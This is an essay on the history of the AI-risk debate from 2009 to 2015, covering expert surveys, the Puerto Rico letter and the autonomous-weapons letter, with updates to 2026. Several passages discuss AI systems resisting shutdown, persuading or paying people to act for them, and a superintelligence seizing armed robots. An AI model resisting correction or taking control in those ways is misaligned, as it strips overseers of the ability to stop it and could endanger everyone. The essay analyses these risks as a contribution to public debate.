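Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most quoted remark of the debate. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, a 2015 interview, he said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought evil AI might be a problem in hundreds or thousands of years. He expected a long wait because translation programs had read far more text than any human could in a lifetime and still translated much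 worse, so people must be learning in some very different way.

Progress in AI has since made most of this out of date. Brooks said that deep learning, the technique behind the recent advances, did not help machines grasp that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, explain how they know something, or work out what would follow if it were false. Language models based on deep learning now do all three. They also translate very well, though they still need far more text than a child does, so Ng was right about the difference in learning but wrong about how much it would hold machines back. In EconTalk's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brooks still expected progress to take much longer than people thought.

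Brooks's doubts about robots have held up better. He argued that a dangerous AI would need hands or tools that could outdo people's, and in November 2026 Robohub reported that a major study of AI still listed intelligence in physical machines among the field's open grand challenges. This limits what an AI could do by itself, but the limit matters less than Brooks supposed, because an AI that can pay or persuade people can get them to do the physical work.

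### Objections about misplaced attention

Ng also objected that the danger was so far off that he did not know how to work on it productively, and he thought the effect of AI on jobs was the bigger worry. Fortune (2016) reports that he had no objection to committees on killer robots, but quotes him as adding "I don't want to be on it". His objection was reasonable in 2014. Even Russell had told GiveWell that the main obstacle to research was the lack of any technical framework, and proposed a retreat of about a dozen researchers to create one. The objection is much weaker now that researchers can test whether real systems obey a request to stop. Ng's concern about jobs remains, but it was never a reason to ignore the other risk.

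The Mars comparison also leaves out that companies were spending billions to make machines more intelligent. Russell later suggested a closer parallel, a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, thought the whole discussion was harmful. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) compared belief in a coming superintelligence to religion, and warned that it served an elite as earlier religions had served priests. Automatic translation, for example, looked like the work of an independent mind but depended on examples that companies took from millions of human translators without paying them. This complaint is more relevant now that models are also trained on the work of writers, artists and programmers. It is compatible with Bostrom's argument, though, because a machine built from unpaid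 work could still be dangerous.

Lanier then imagined cheap little assassination drones, made on 3-D printers. In one version teenagers or terrorists send them out to kill people, and in the other an AI does. He argued that the harm comes from the drones, whoever or whatever controls them, and that talk of AI distracts people from the political problem of stopping their spread.

MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) replied that this was like crediting human dominance to our bodies instead of our intelligence. Chimpanzees have hands too, but they aren't dominant. Russell's argument about numbers is another objection. Without software that picks targets, a million drones would need something like a million operators, so the algorithm makes the massacre possible. Lanier was right that a ban on the physical weapons would help against both teenagers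 and machines, but it would help less against a superintelligence, which could design a weapon that nobody had thought to ban.

### Bostrom and Russell since then

Russell has spent much of the time since 2014 on the idea from the Metro, which he explained in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He wants machines that are uncertain what people want and therefore have a reason to let people stop them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a robot estimates its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it lets the owner switch it off whenever the plan is bad, the loss disappears and the expected value is 6. A robot that was certain the plan was worth 10 would gain nothing by letting him decide.

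This solves the problem of the chess robot only while the robot is unsure and believes that its owner knows better. Developers have not built today's leading models this way. In 2023 Russell signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months, and he still wants a ban on autonomous weapons.

Bostrom has since changed his focus, and his 2024 book *Deep Utopia* is about what people would live for if superintelligence went well. In a 2026 paper on when to build it, he compared the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. If superintelligence offered a person with 40 years left a 20% chance of living another 1,000 years and an 80% chance of immediate death, their expected remaining life would be 200 years, five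 times as long.

That sum includes only people who already exist, and Bostrom presented the paper as an analysis from that standpoint, not as his final view. His 2013 paper counts future generations, and by its reasoning even a small reduction in the risk would justify a delay of decades.

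## What AI researchers believed between 2009 and early 2015

Russell was one AI researcher among thousands. The best evidence of what the rest of the field believed comes from a panel of leading researchers in 2009, a survey in 2012 and 2013, and a conference and open letter in January 2015. The panel doubted that machines would escape human control, the people surveyed put the chance of a bad outcome at almost one in three, and thousands signed the letter within about a week. The apparent rapid change in opinion may not be real, because the three involved different people and different questions, and researchers could have agreed with all of them without changing their minds.

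### The 2009 panel

Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz set up the panel in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members. They included Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later argued in public against the warnings about superintelligence, and Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team behind Stanley, a driverless car that won a desert race in 2005. Nobody from the Singularity Institute was a member.

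After several months of emails and phone calls, 19 of the members met for a weekend in February 2009 at Asilomar, on the California coast. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genes, during a moratorium on such research. Horvitz and Selman did not want to make too much of the comparison. The biologists had to act because their field was moving so fast, whereas AI researchers openly called their progress somewhat disappointing.

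One of the panel's three subgroups examined popular hopes and fears about the long run, and was sceptical about both an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. It suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were. It also wanted research on ways to verify what complex systems might do. Some panellists wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that technical work could show how likely one was.

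These recommendations are hard to reconcile. If nobody had yet defined an intelligence explosion clearly enough to estimate its likelihood, the panel had little basis for assuring people that the likelihood was low. Horvitz and Selman's interim report gives the panel's conclusions but not its reasons, and no vote or probabilities, so we can't tell whether "low" meant one in ten or one in a million.

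Another subgroup looked at nearer-term problems. Its members wanted machines that could explain their reasoning and hand control back to people smoothly, and they worried that criminals or hostile governments would misuse AI. They imagined malicious software that would study a person for a long time and then secretly do something harmful, although the chairs knew of no such case.

The subgroup on ethics and law discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system did unexpected damage, and how people would react to machines that faked emotions. It mentioned weapons only once, listing the targeting of weapons alongside medical treatment as an example of a high-stakes decision that machines might one day make or advise on. The panel did not connect weapons with the loss of control that the first subgroup had discussed, or mention an arms race.

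### Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review, in answer to Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045.

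Their main reason was what they called the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they find more special cases and need more theories, so each further step takes more work. Scanning the brain would not avoid this problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reported their comparison with a bird, whose flight cannot be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy without also knowing how all the parts work together.

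Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month. He argued that the brain could not be as complicated as they feared, because the design information in the human genome would fit into about 50 million bytes, less than many computer programs. He also recalled that halfway through the genome project's planned fifteen years, critics had pointed out that it was only 1% complete. But the amount sequenced was doubling every year, so seven more years at that rate would be enough to finish.

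The argument about the genome shows that the instructions for growing a brain are short, but short instructions can still be hard to understand, just as a short coded message can be hard to read. The argument about doublings is weaker. The sequencers could tell when they had finished 1% of the genome because they knew how many letters it had, but nobody knew how much there was to understand about the brain, or whether understanding was doubling at all.

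Developers have since made most of their progress by building software from scratch, but they train large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data instead of writing out everything the software needs to know. The networks acquire abilities that nobody programmed. The complexity brake is strongest when people must understand each part before they can build it, and training avoids much of that work. Allen and Greaves were right that faster computers would not be enough and that a detailed understanding of the brain was far off, but they overestimated how much these limits would matter.

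### The Müller and Bostrom survey

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a short questionnaire asking for numerical estimates to about 550 people in four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. They avoided terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "singularity", which respondents might associate with particular camps, and coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine able to do the work of most professions as well as an ordinary person, or better. This is close to human-level AI, but it covers jobs rather than all intellectual tasks.

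Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine, assuming no major disruption held science back. Then, assuming the machine would exist at some point, they estimated how soon superintelligence would follow and how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be. The "bad" column below includes the answers in the "catastrophe" column, which the questionnaire called "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

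| Group | Answers | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that (median) | Chance of a bad or extremely bad effect (mean) | Chance of existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 35% | 18% |
| Two Oxford conferences on general AI, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 36% | 24% |
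| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 19% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 21% | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 31% | 18% |

The best-known results are the 2040 date and the 31% figure. The 31% is the average probability that respondents gave to a bad outcome, not the share of experts who expected one. An average of 30%, for example, could mean that all the experts thought the chance was 30%, or that three in ten were certain of disaster and the rest were certain that all would be well. Respondents gave good or extremely good outcomes an average probability of 52%.

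Both figures depended heavily on who was invited and who replied. The Oxford group supplied 42% of the answers, which brought the overall median down to 2040 even though the other three groups chose 2048 or later. Its members had gone to a conference on building general AI, so they presumably thought it worth attempting. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended, and people who knew them were more willing to reply. If everyone invited had replied, and had answered like the respondents in their group, the average chance of a bad effect would fall from 31% to 25%, and that of existential catastrophe from 18% to 12%.

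That adjustment assumes that the people who didn't reply thought like those who did. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI who had given a keynote at the 2011 conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To find out whether others felt the same, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them to answer. Three did, and all three expected the machine earlier than their group's average. The check was weak, because the other 25 still did not answer and may have been the ones who agreed with Dreyfus.

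The most cited authors are the most informative group, because Müller and Bostrom chose them for their work in AI rather than for attending a particular event. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, also judged this part of the survey the most reliable. But the group consists of 29 people, who were older than the average academic and had earned many of their citations with methods that later fell out of use. They also disagreed widely about when there would be an even chance of human-level machine intelligence, with a standard deviation of 110 years in their dates.

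Müller and Bostrom left answers of "never" out of the medians, which made the dates a little earlier. Seven respondents gave that answer for an even chance and 28 for a 90% chance. The 90% date of 2075 is therefore the midpoint among those who thought the machine would ever become that likely. It would be later if the 28 had counted as later than any year.

Some people may also have answered carelessly. When asked which kinds of research would contribute most, about 30 respondents ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim". Anyone who believed that should also have ticked "never" when asked when the chance would reach 10%, but only two people did.

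### How wording moves the dates

Survey answers can depend as much on the wording of the question as on who responds. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, the organisers asked 123 people for the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". On the same day, the organisers also asked when people would understand the brain's mental steps well enough to simulate human thought by machine, and only 21% of the 89 who answered chose "never". Müller and Bostrom asked a different question from either of these, so their later survey can't show that researchers had become more optimistic since 2006.

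A larger survey in 2016, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), tested the effect directly. The blog Slate Star Codex picked out the strangest result. Machine-learning researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2062, but they put the same milestone for every occupation at 2139. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. The 77-year gap may exist because people find it easier to imagine a machine doing tasks in general than one replacing a surgeon or a teacher.

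AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) found that seven surveys had put the median date for an even chance of human-level AI between 2035 and 2050. Some of those surveys drew on overlapping groups, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. An FHI survey at a 2011 conference had 35 responses and a median of 2050, and Müller and Bostrom noted that many of its participants had also attended a 2009 conference on general AI where others had run a survey. Müller and Bostrom's own survey had a median of 2040, which was 27 years ahead and fits the usual habit of putting human-level AI about 25 years away.

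The survey's stated aim was to gauge perceptions, not to make well-founded predictions, and it succeeded at that. In 2013, even the most cited AI researchers who replied did not treat an existential catastrophe as absurd, giving it an average probability of 8% if high-level machine intelligence arrived. But the questionnaire had no question about how a catastrophe would happen and did not mention weapons. Its question about harm concerned machines that could do most jobs, not superintelligence specifically. A researcher worried about mass unemployment or war could have given the same answer as one worried about a machine that resists being switched off.

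### Puerto Rico and the open letter

In January 2015 more than 70 people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss the future of AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), Tallinn, the institute and the Cambridge centre supported the meeting. The organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could share a talk without the speaker's permission. Horvitz and Selman served on the organising committee with Russell, Tegmark and the three founders of DeepMind, a London company Google had bought a year earlier.

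The programme had sessions on economics, on how and when people might create human-level AI, on law and ethics, and on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke in the intelligence explosion session, and the panellists included Vinge and Yudkowsky. No prominent opponent of the idea was listed for that session. Robin Hanson, who had objected to Chalmers's version of it, was on the economics panel.

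According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call*, Heather Roff of the University of Denver, a member of ICRAC, gave a talk on autonomous weapons in the session on law. The conference therefore covered autonomous weapons and superintelligent machines in separate sessions.

Soon afterwards the institute released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It describes steady progress in AI and the possibility of ending disease and poverty, then calls for research to make AI reliable and useful to society, so that systems "do what we want them to do". It mentions neither superintelligence nor weapons, so people could sign it without believing in any particular danger. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatures on 11 January, and a week later there were more than 4,000.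 Etzioni was among the first to sign, a month after he had criticised the pessimists in print.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) gave the details in a twelve-page document with the same title. They put autonomous weapons among the short-term questions and, without taking a side, listed points that campaigners and their critics were already debating, such as whether the weapons could obey the laws of war and whether anyone could enforce a ban. They may have written this part in a hurry, because the source they cite on whether the weapons could obey the law is an article about environmental treaties whose title begins with the word "autonomous".

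Most of the document is about making systems reliable, which it divides into four problems:

- **Verification** means proving that a system meets its specification.
- **Validity** means making sure that the specification is what people really want. A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible might keep emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt.
- **Security** means stopping outsiders from manipulating the system.
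- **Control** means being able to correct it once it is running.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark discussed the same four problems in the section on the long term. For example, just as a driverless car must let its driver take over, a much more capable machine must let people switch it off. They cited Omohundro and Bostrom for the argument that a system pursuing a task would naturally avoid being stopped. They also wrote that the probability of human-level AI was not negligible, and that this was enough to justify some research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They did not claim that human-level AI was near or even likely.

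This design let people who disagreed about superintelligence support the same research. A method for proving that a car's software is safe might also help with a more powerful system later. It may not be enough, because ordinary work on cars would not solve a problem the drafters noted with machines that rewrite themselves. A sufficiently powerful formal system cannot straightforwardly prove that a similar system is reliable.

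The document was presented as a continuation of the 2009 panel's work, and quoted the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion. But the quotation was shortened, with dots replacing the panel's scepticism about a coming singularity and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The document also left out the suggestion that experts should tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The claim of continuity is partly fair, because the panel had recommended research on verification, but the shortened quotation makes the document and the panel seem closer on loss of control than they were.

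### Why the mood had changed

Selman was the best placed to explain the change, since he had co-chaired the panel and then spoke in Puerto Rico. He attributed it mainly to progress in machine perception. For decades researchers had written programs that could plan and reason if they were given a description of their surroundings. But robots could hardly see, and Selman pointed out that even Stanley had driven "blind". Once machines could recognise objects and speech, developers could combine those abilities with the earlier planning and reasoning programs.

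He also named deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Its central ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power to work well. Many researchers had given up on neural networks before the breakthrough, which nobody had predicted. His other reasons included data from large numbers of people online and unprecedented commercial investment by Google, Facebook and Baidu.

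This new evidence supports the belief that AI was advancing faster. In the 2016 survey, 67% of researchers thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and only 10% thought it had been faster in the first half. But the new evidence is much less relevant to whether people would lose control of AI. Being able to recognise cats doesn't make a program more likely to resist being switched off. In 2015, the case for worrying about loss of control still rested on the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom, and Selman listed no such argument among the reasons for the change.

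The choice of participants also mattered. Only five of the 2009 panel's 25 members appear among the biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015). About a quarter of the people listed there had founded or worked for one of four institutes concerned with existential risk, none of which had anyone on the 2009 panel. Some of the newcomers from industry had not changed their minds either. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had written his doctoral thesis on theoretical models of superintelligent machines under Marcus Hutter. He had believed all along that such machines were possible, and by 2015 he was important enough for his view to matter.

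Eight of the 25 panellists, including both chairs, were among the first to sign the letter. That shows a wider continuity than the conference does, but not that any of the eight had abandoned the panel's scepticism, because the letter didn't require them to. Suppose a researcher believed throughout these years that human-level AI, if it came, had an 8% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He could honestly have called such an outcome unlikely in 2009, contributed to an alarming survey average in 2013, and signed the letter in 2015 because an 8% chance is ample reason for research.

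Some AI researchers had also taken the risk seriously before 2009. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie took in the early 1970s. When he asked about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

New evidence therefore probably explains why many researchers expected faster progress, and the arguments explain what worried those who were concerned. But much of the apparent swing from scepticism to alarm came from asking different people a question that was easier to agree with. Polling the same 25 panellists again would have measured any change in opinion better than collecting thousands of signatures. Some researchers remained sceptical. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*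 (Burton, Koenig and colleagues, 2017) still judged the singularity a low-probability problem compared with others such as jobs and killer robots, though with extremely high stakes. Toby Walsh, a co-author, had been among the first to sign the letter.

Selman saw no consensus on what to do about human-level AI. The biologists of 1975 had a simpler problem, because the dangers were immediate and they could contain their experiments in secure laboratories. He thought AI researchers could agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, which thousands of them would call for in a letter that July. Restricting the underlying technologies would be much harder, since these included face recognition, which already existed, and the autonomy that driverless cars and trading systems need.

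He meant agreement among researchers, not governments. For AI in general he preferred safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate AI module that monitors the system while it runs.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents saw at least a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2022. Its failure to arrive by then does not prove them wrong, since an event with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten. It has not clearly arrived by December 2026 either. Most professions involve physical work or long stretches of responsibility that AI still handles badly. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That is far beyond what AI could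 do in 2013, but an employee who finished fewer than half of such tasks would not count as a typical professional.

Forecasts of particular abilities are easier to check, and some were far too cautious. At a 2009 conference on general AI, 21 enthusiasts gave an even chance of a machine passing an exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, and of one doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. Language models could pass the exam years before 2030. In November 2026, nineteen years before the second date, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, although there is no Nobel Prize in that subject.

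In his 2015 slides, Selman illustrated the common sense that machines still lacked with a sentence about a large ball that crashes through a table because it was made of Styrofoam. The reader has to work out whether "it" is the ball or the table. Language models now answer such questions routinely.

The experts were worse at predicting how progress would come. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents in 2012 and 2013 which research would contribute most, letting them choose as many answers as they liked. Cognitive science was the most popular answer, at 48%. Only 40% chose artificial neural networks, 37% faster hardware and 36% large datasets, the three things combined to produce today's leading models. People who mostly failed to pick the right method can't have had very good grounds for the dates they predicted, whether early or late.

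The 2016 respondents gave a later date, 2062, than the 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey, but they were judging a harder test, since the machines had to beat people at every task and do it more cheaply. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported a survey of 296 researchers who had presented at two large machine-learning conferences. It used another definition, under which machines together could do almost all economically relevant tasks. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the date for an even chance was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. Researchers evidently revise their forecasts quickly when they see a machine do something new. This is sensible, but it means that a date forecast to be 30 years away may change by the next survey.

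All these questions treat human-level AI as a point that machines reach before superintelligence. The machines of 2026 don't fit that order, because they can outdo nearly every mathematician at some problems while intelligence in physical machines, as Robohub reported, is still unsolved. A machine could therefore become dangerous in some fields, such as hacking or persuasion, well before it met a definition of human-level AI based on most human professions.

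The estimates of catastrophe are the hardest to check because they concern what would happen after the creation of a machine that does not yet exist. There has been no large-scale loss of control so far, as the 2009 panel expected, but this does not show whether a 1% or a 50% chance of catastrophe was the better estimate.

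## The July 2015 letter against autonomous weapons and its outcome

On 28 July 2015, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires, the Future of Life Institute released an open letter asking governments to ban "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Its first open letter that year, in January, had made a less controversial request for research. According to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015), the July letter was Stuart Russell's idea. He had addressed a UN meeting in Geneva that April, where he was popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela but not with the Americans or the British. Russell recalls that supporters of a treaty then realised they needed more than PowerPoint presentations.

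*Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reported that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people signed within about a day. The researchers included 14 current and past presidents of the field's professional bodies. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including 4,667 AI researchers. Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed, and so did Tallinn and Price, according to CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015). Gizmodo's *Leading Experts Sign an Open Letter Calling For a Ban* adds the physicist Frank Wilczek, which means that Hawking and his three co-authors on the 2014 article all signed. It also lists Daniel Dennett, who had told Chalmers that talk of a singularity distracted people from more important problems, so people could evidently want the ban without fearing superintelligence.

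### What the signatories argued

The letter defines autonomous weapons as ones that "select and engage targets without human intervention" (reproduced in Stop Killer Robots, 2015). Its example is an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit a description and kills them. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones don't count, because people choose their targets. The definition is close to the Pentagon's, but the proposed ban covers only offensive weapons, so ships could keep the guns that shoot down incoming missiles. The line between offence and defence is not always clear, though. A sentry gun that guards a border becomes an offensive weapon if an army drives it across on a truck.

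The signatories wrote that autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". Human Rights Watch had estimated 20 to 30 years, while Russell's colleagues in robotics told him "18 months, tops". Russell pointed out that the components already existed, since quadcopters could fly in formation through narrow windows and the software in self-driving cars could track people on video. He thought a weapon would be easier to build than a self-driving car, because a car must not make mistakes, but an army would accept a weapon that works 80% of the time and could send three to make sure.

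If three weapons each have an 80% chance of working, independently of one another, the chance that at least one works is 99.2% (1 − 0.2³). Sending three is safer only if a weapon that fails misses everyone. If a weapon that fails kills the wrong person, sending three gives a 49% chance of at least one such death (1 − 0.8³). This difference probably explains much of the disagreement about dates. Russell's colleagues were estimating when someone could build a machine that finds and kills people, while Human Rights Watch doubted that a machine could ever do so lawfully.

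The signatories' main argument was that if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons would not require expensive or hard-to-obtain materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. The signatories expected that terrorists, dictators and warlords would then get them on the black market and use them for assassinations, repression and ethnic killing.

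The argument that cheap parts would lead to wide ownership of autonomous weapons is convincing, especially since anyone who steals the software can copy it for free. The claim that an arms race was almost inevitable had weaker support. Biological weapons are also cheap, yet most countries have chosen not to build them, and the signatories hoped for similar restraint with autonomous weapons.

The letter's signatories also had a professional motive. They argued that most AI researchers, like most chemists and biologists, did not want to build weapons and did not want others to tarnish their field by doing so, because a public backlash might deprive society of AI's benefits. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, even worried that people tricked into seeing AI as an apocalyptic threat might target researchers.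 A ban therefore appealed both to the researchers who had started the talk of extinction and to those who disliked it.

The letter warns of mass killing and instability, and does not mention extinction or superintelligence. It also doesn't quite make the competition claim. The arms race it describes ends with cheap weapons in the hands of people who would misuse them, but the weapons still do what their owners want.

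The letter's supporters used stronger language than the letter itself. The organisers' accompanying article, The Conversation's *Open letter we must stop killer robots before they are built* (2015), predicted "a vicious impact on the whole of mankind". Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, published that August, compared the letter with an earlier one in which scientists had warned that nuclear arms put humanity at risk of total destruction. A separate argument is needed to show that autonomous weapons carry the same risk, though such language makes it easy to assume they do.

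### How the weapons might endanger everyone

Russell has done the most to argue that the weapons could kill on an enormous scale. In 2017 he helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny quadcopters attack the US Congress and university students. Many of his colleagues in AI mistook the film's fictional sales pitch for a real one. The defence analyst Paul Scharre criticised the film and continued his dispute with Russell, Tegmark and two others in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018).

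Russell's argument about autonomous weapons is strong as a warning about a massacre of a million people, but weak as a warning about extinction. At his figure of a million drones to a shipping container, enough drones to kill eight billion people would fit into 8,000 containers, fewer than one large ship can carry, so the number needed is less of an obstacle than one might expect. But each drone kills at most one person and can't reproduce as a virus does. The attacker would have to deliver billions of them all over the world and find people who had gone indoors and put up nets. He would also have to want everyone dead. Russell points out that these weapons can kill one group while sparing another and leaving the buildings standing, which makes them attractive for genocide but a strange choice for killing everyone.

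A lasting dictatorship seems more plausible. As Human Rights Watch had warned, a dictator's robots would not refuse to fire on a crowd. Such a regime could count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, but it would have to cover the whole world and be impossible to overthrow. The signatories mentioned dictators, but not a regime of that kind.

Autonomous weapons could also start a war that nobody intended. Russell mentions a false alarm that sets off real, automated retaliation, and writes that military planners already take this risk seriously. He adds that a conflict could grow smoothly from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious line, whereas everyone would notice the first use of a nuclear weapon. *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, a 2016 guest post in IEEE Spectrum, argued that the threat to all of us is war, not an evil machine with its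 own motives.

Suppose, using invented figures, that two rival countries each have one serious false alarm a year, or 40 between them in twenty years. If an officer checks every alarm and catches 99 in 100 of the false ones, the chance that at least one gets through in that time is 33% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). If the response is automatic, the first false alarm starts the shooting, probably within a year. An officer with a minute to decide might do much worse than 99 in 100, as the Patriot crews did in 2003.

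Of the routes to a worldwide catastrophe, the best supported is a clash of autonomous weapons that triggers a nuclear war. It doesn't require highly intelligent machines or anyone who wants humanity to die, and the nuclear weapons that would cause most of the deaths already exist. But a clash of drones would not lead directly to a nuclear launch, because leaders would have to order the launch unless they had automated that decision too. Many people might survive even a nuclear war, so extinction would depend on how severe the war was.

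The remaining possibility is that armies hand machines more and more control because their rivals do. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*, whose author had signed the letter, predicted that once machines became more intelligent than humans, people could only watch as rival systems tried to outwit each other. It called this a potential "end-game scenario" that the signatories were trying to avoid. Some of them may have had it in mind, but the letter contains no such argument.

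Vinge and Omohundro had made the general argument, in which extinction follows only if somebody builds a superintelligence that people can't control. Such a machine could seize armed robots, and the race to build those robots would give governments a reason to develop superintelligence. A ban on autonomous weapons would remove only part of that reason, because the same pressure for speed exists in cyber warfare and finance.

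### Critics and signatories

Evan Ackerman, who wrote for IEEE Spectrum, thought nobody could stop armed robots from existing, so people should try to make them ethical. In the passages that Gizmodo quotes, he argued that a robot could use sensors to detect whether someone has a weapon, is pointing it or has fired it. He compared armed robots to self-driving cars, which he thought were worth having even if they drove only 5% more safely than their owners, and said we might be obliged to develop the robots if they could reduce casualties. Ronald Arkin, who had been making a similar case for years, again called a ban premature in a piece that Georgia Tech (2015) publicised.

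Ackerman's tests suit a robot under attack, but the letter's example is a quadcopter that searches for people. The comparison with cars also assumes that the amount of fighting stays the same. If robots killed half as many civilians per attack, but governments launched three times as many attacks because no soldiers were at risk, civilian deaths would rise by 50%. Russell makes this objection without the numbers, arguing that autonomous weapons may be used more often than the drones then in use, by different people and for different purposes. Neither side knew how much more often they would be used, so Ackerman could still turn out to be right about total civilian deaths.

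Russell rejected the idea that wars between robots would spare soldiers. If that worked, he wrote, countries could settle their wars by playing tiddlywinks. He thinks wars end when one side can't bear any more death and destruction.

Jai Galliott, a robotics researcher who had once supported the campaign against autonomous weapons, attacked the letter more directly in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (2015), calling it misguided and perhaps reckless. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who had helped to publish the letter, replied to Galliott's four arguments with *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, published in The Conversation.

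Galliott argued that no robot kills without human intervention, because people design it, build it and decide to use it. Walsh called this false and cited the South Korean sentry gun, which in automatic mode can identify and kill people up to four kilometres away. They meant different things by "intervention". Galliott was right that people remain involved and can be held responsible, but that doesn't rebut the letter, which is about who picks the target.

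Galliott also pointed out that navies already had weapons of this kind in their anti-missile guns. Walsh replied that the ban would not cover defensive weapons, and that it wouldn't matter if some offensive ones already existed, because countries had destroyed 46 million landmines since agreeing to ban them. This is a good answer, although the Korean gun Walsh had just used as an example is arguably defensive too.

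Galliott's weakest claim was that the signatories were really afraid of sentient robots. He offered no evidence for it and spent much of his article arguing that such robots will never exist. Walsh answered that stupid robots would be bad enough, and that the ban was meant to prevent swarms of armed quadcopters.

Galliott and Walsh's most useful disagreement was about whether bans work. Galliott thought UN bans were virtually useless, because "bad guys" ignore them and people still lose legs to newly laid mines. Walsh replied that the bans on biological weapons and blinding lasers had been very successful, and that stigma had limited the weapons' use even where countries had broken or not signed a treaty. He overstated the success of the biological weapons ban, since the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years after signing it. But a ban can save many lives without being perfect,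 so the continuing injuries Galliott cited show only that the mine ban was incomplete. Neither man discussed the harder problem of checking compliance, which is much more difficult for software than for mines.

Walsh also listed the US Defense Department among the supporters of a ban "for the time being". That was wrong, because the department's 2012 directive did not prohibit any type of weapon outright. Some signatories later became less insistent. The Cipher Brief's *Killer robots drive concern* notes that a later letter, signed by many of the same people, called autonomous weapons a Pandora's box but did not ask for a treaty to ban them.

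### Treaty talks since 2015

The members of the Convention on Conventional Weapons have continued to discuss autonomous weapons. They decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. According to Russell, the United States and Russia used this power to prevent a binding treaty from being considered, and in 2021 the United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead.

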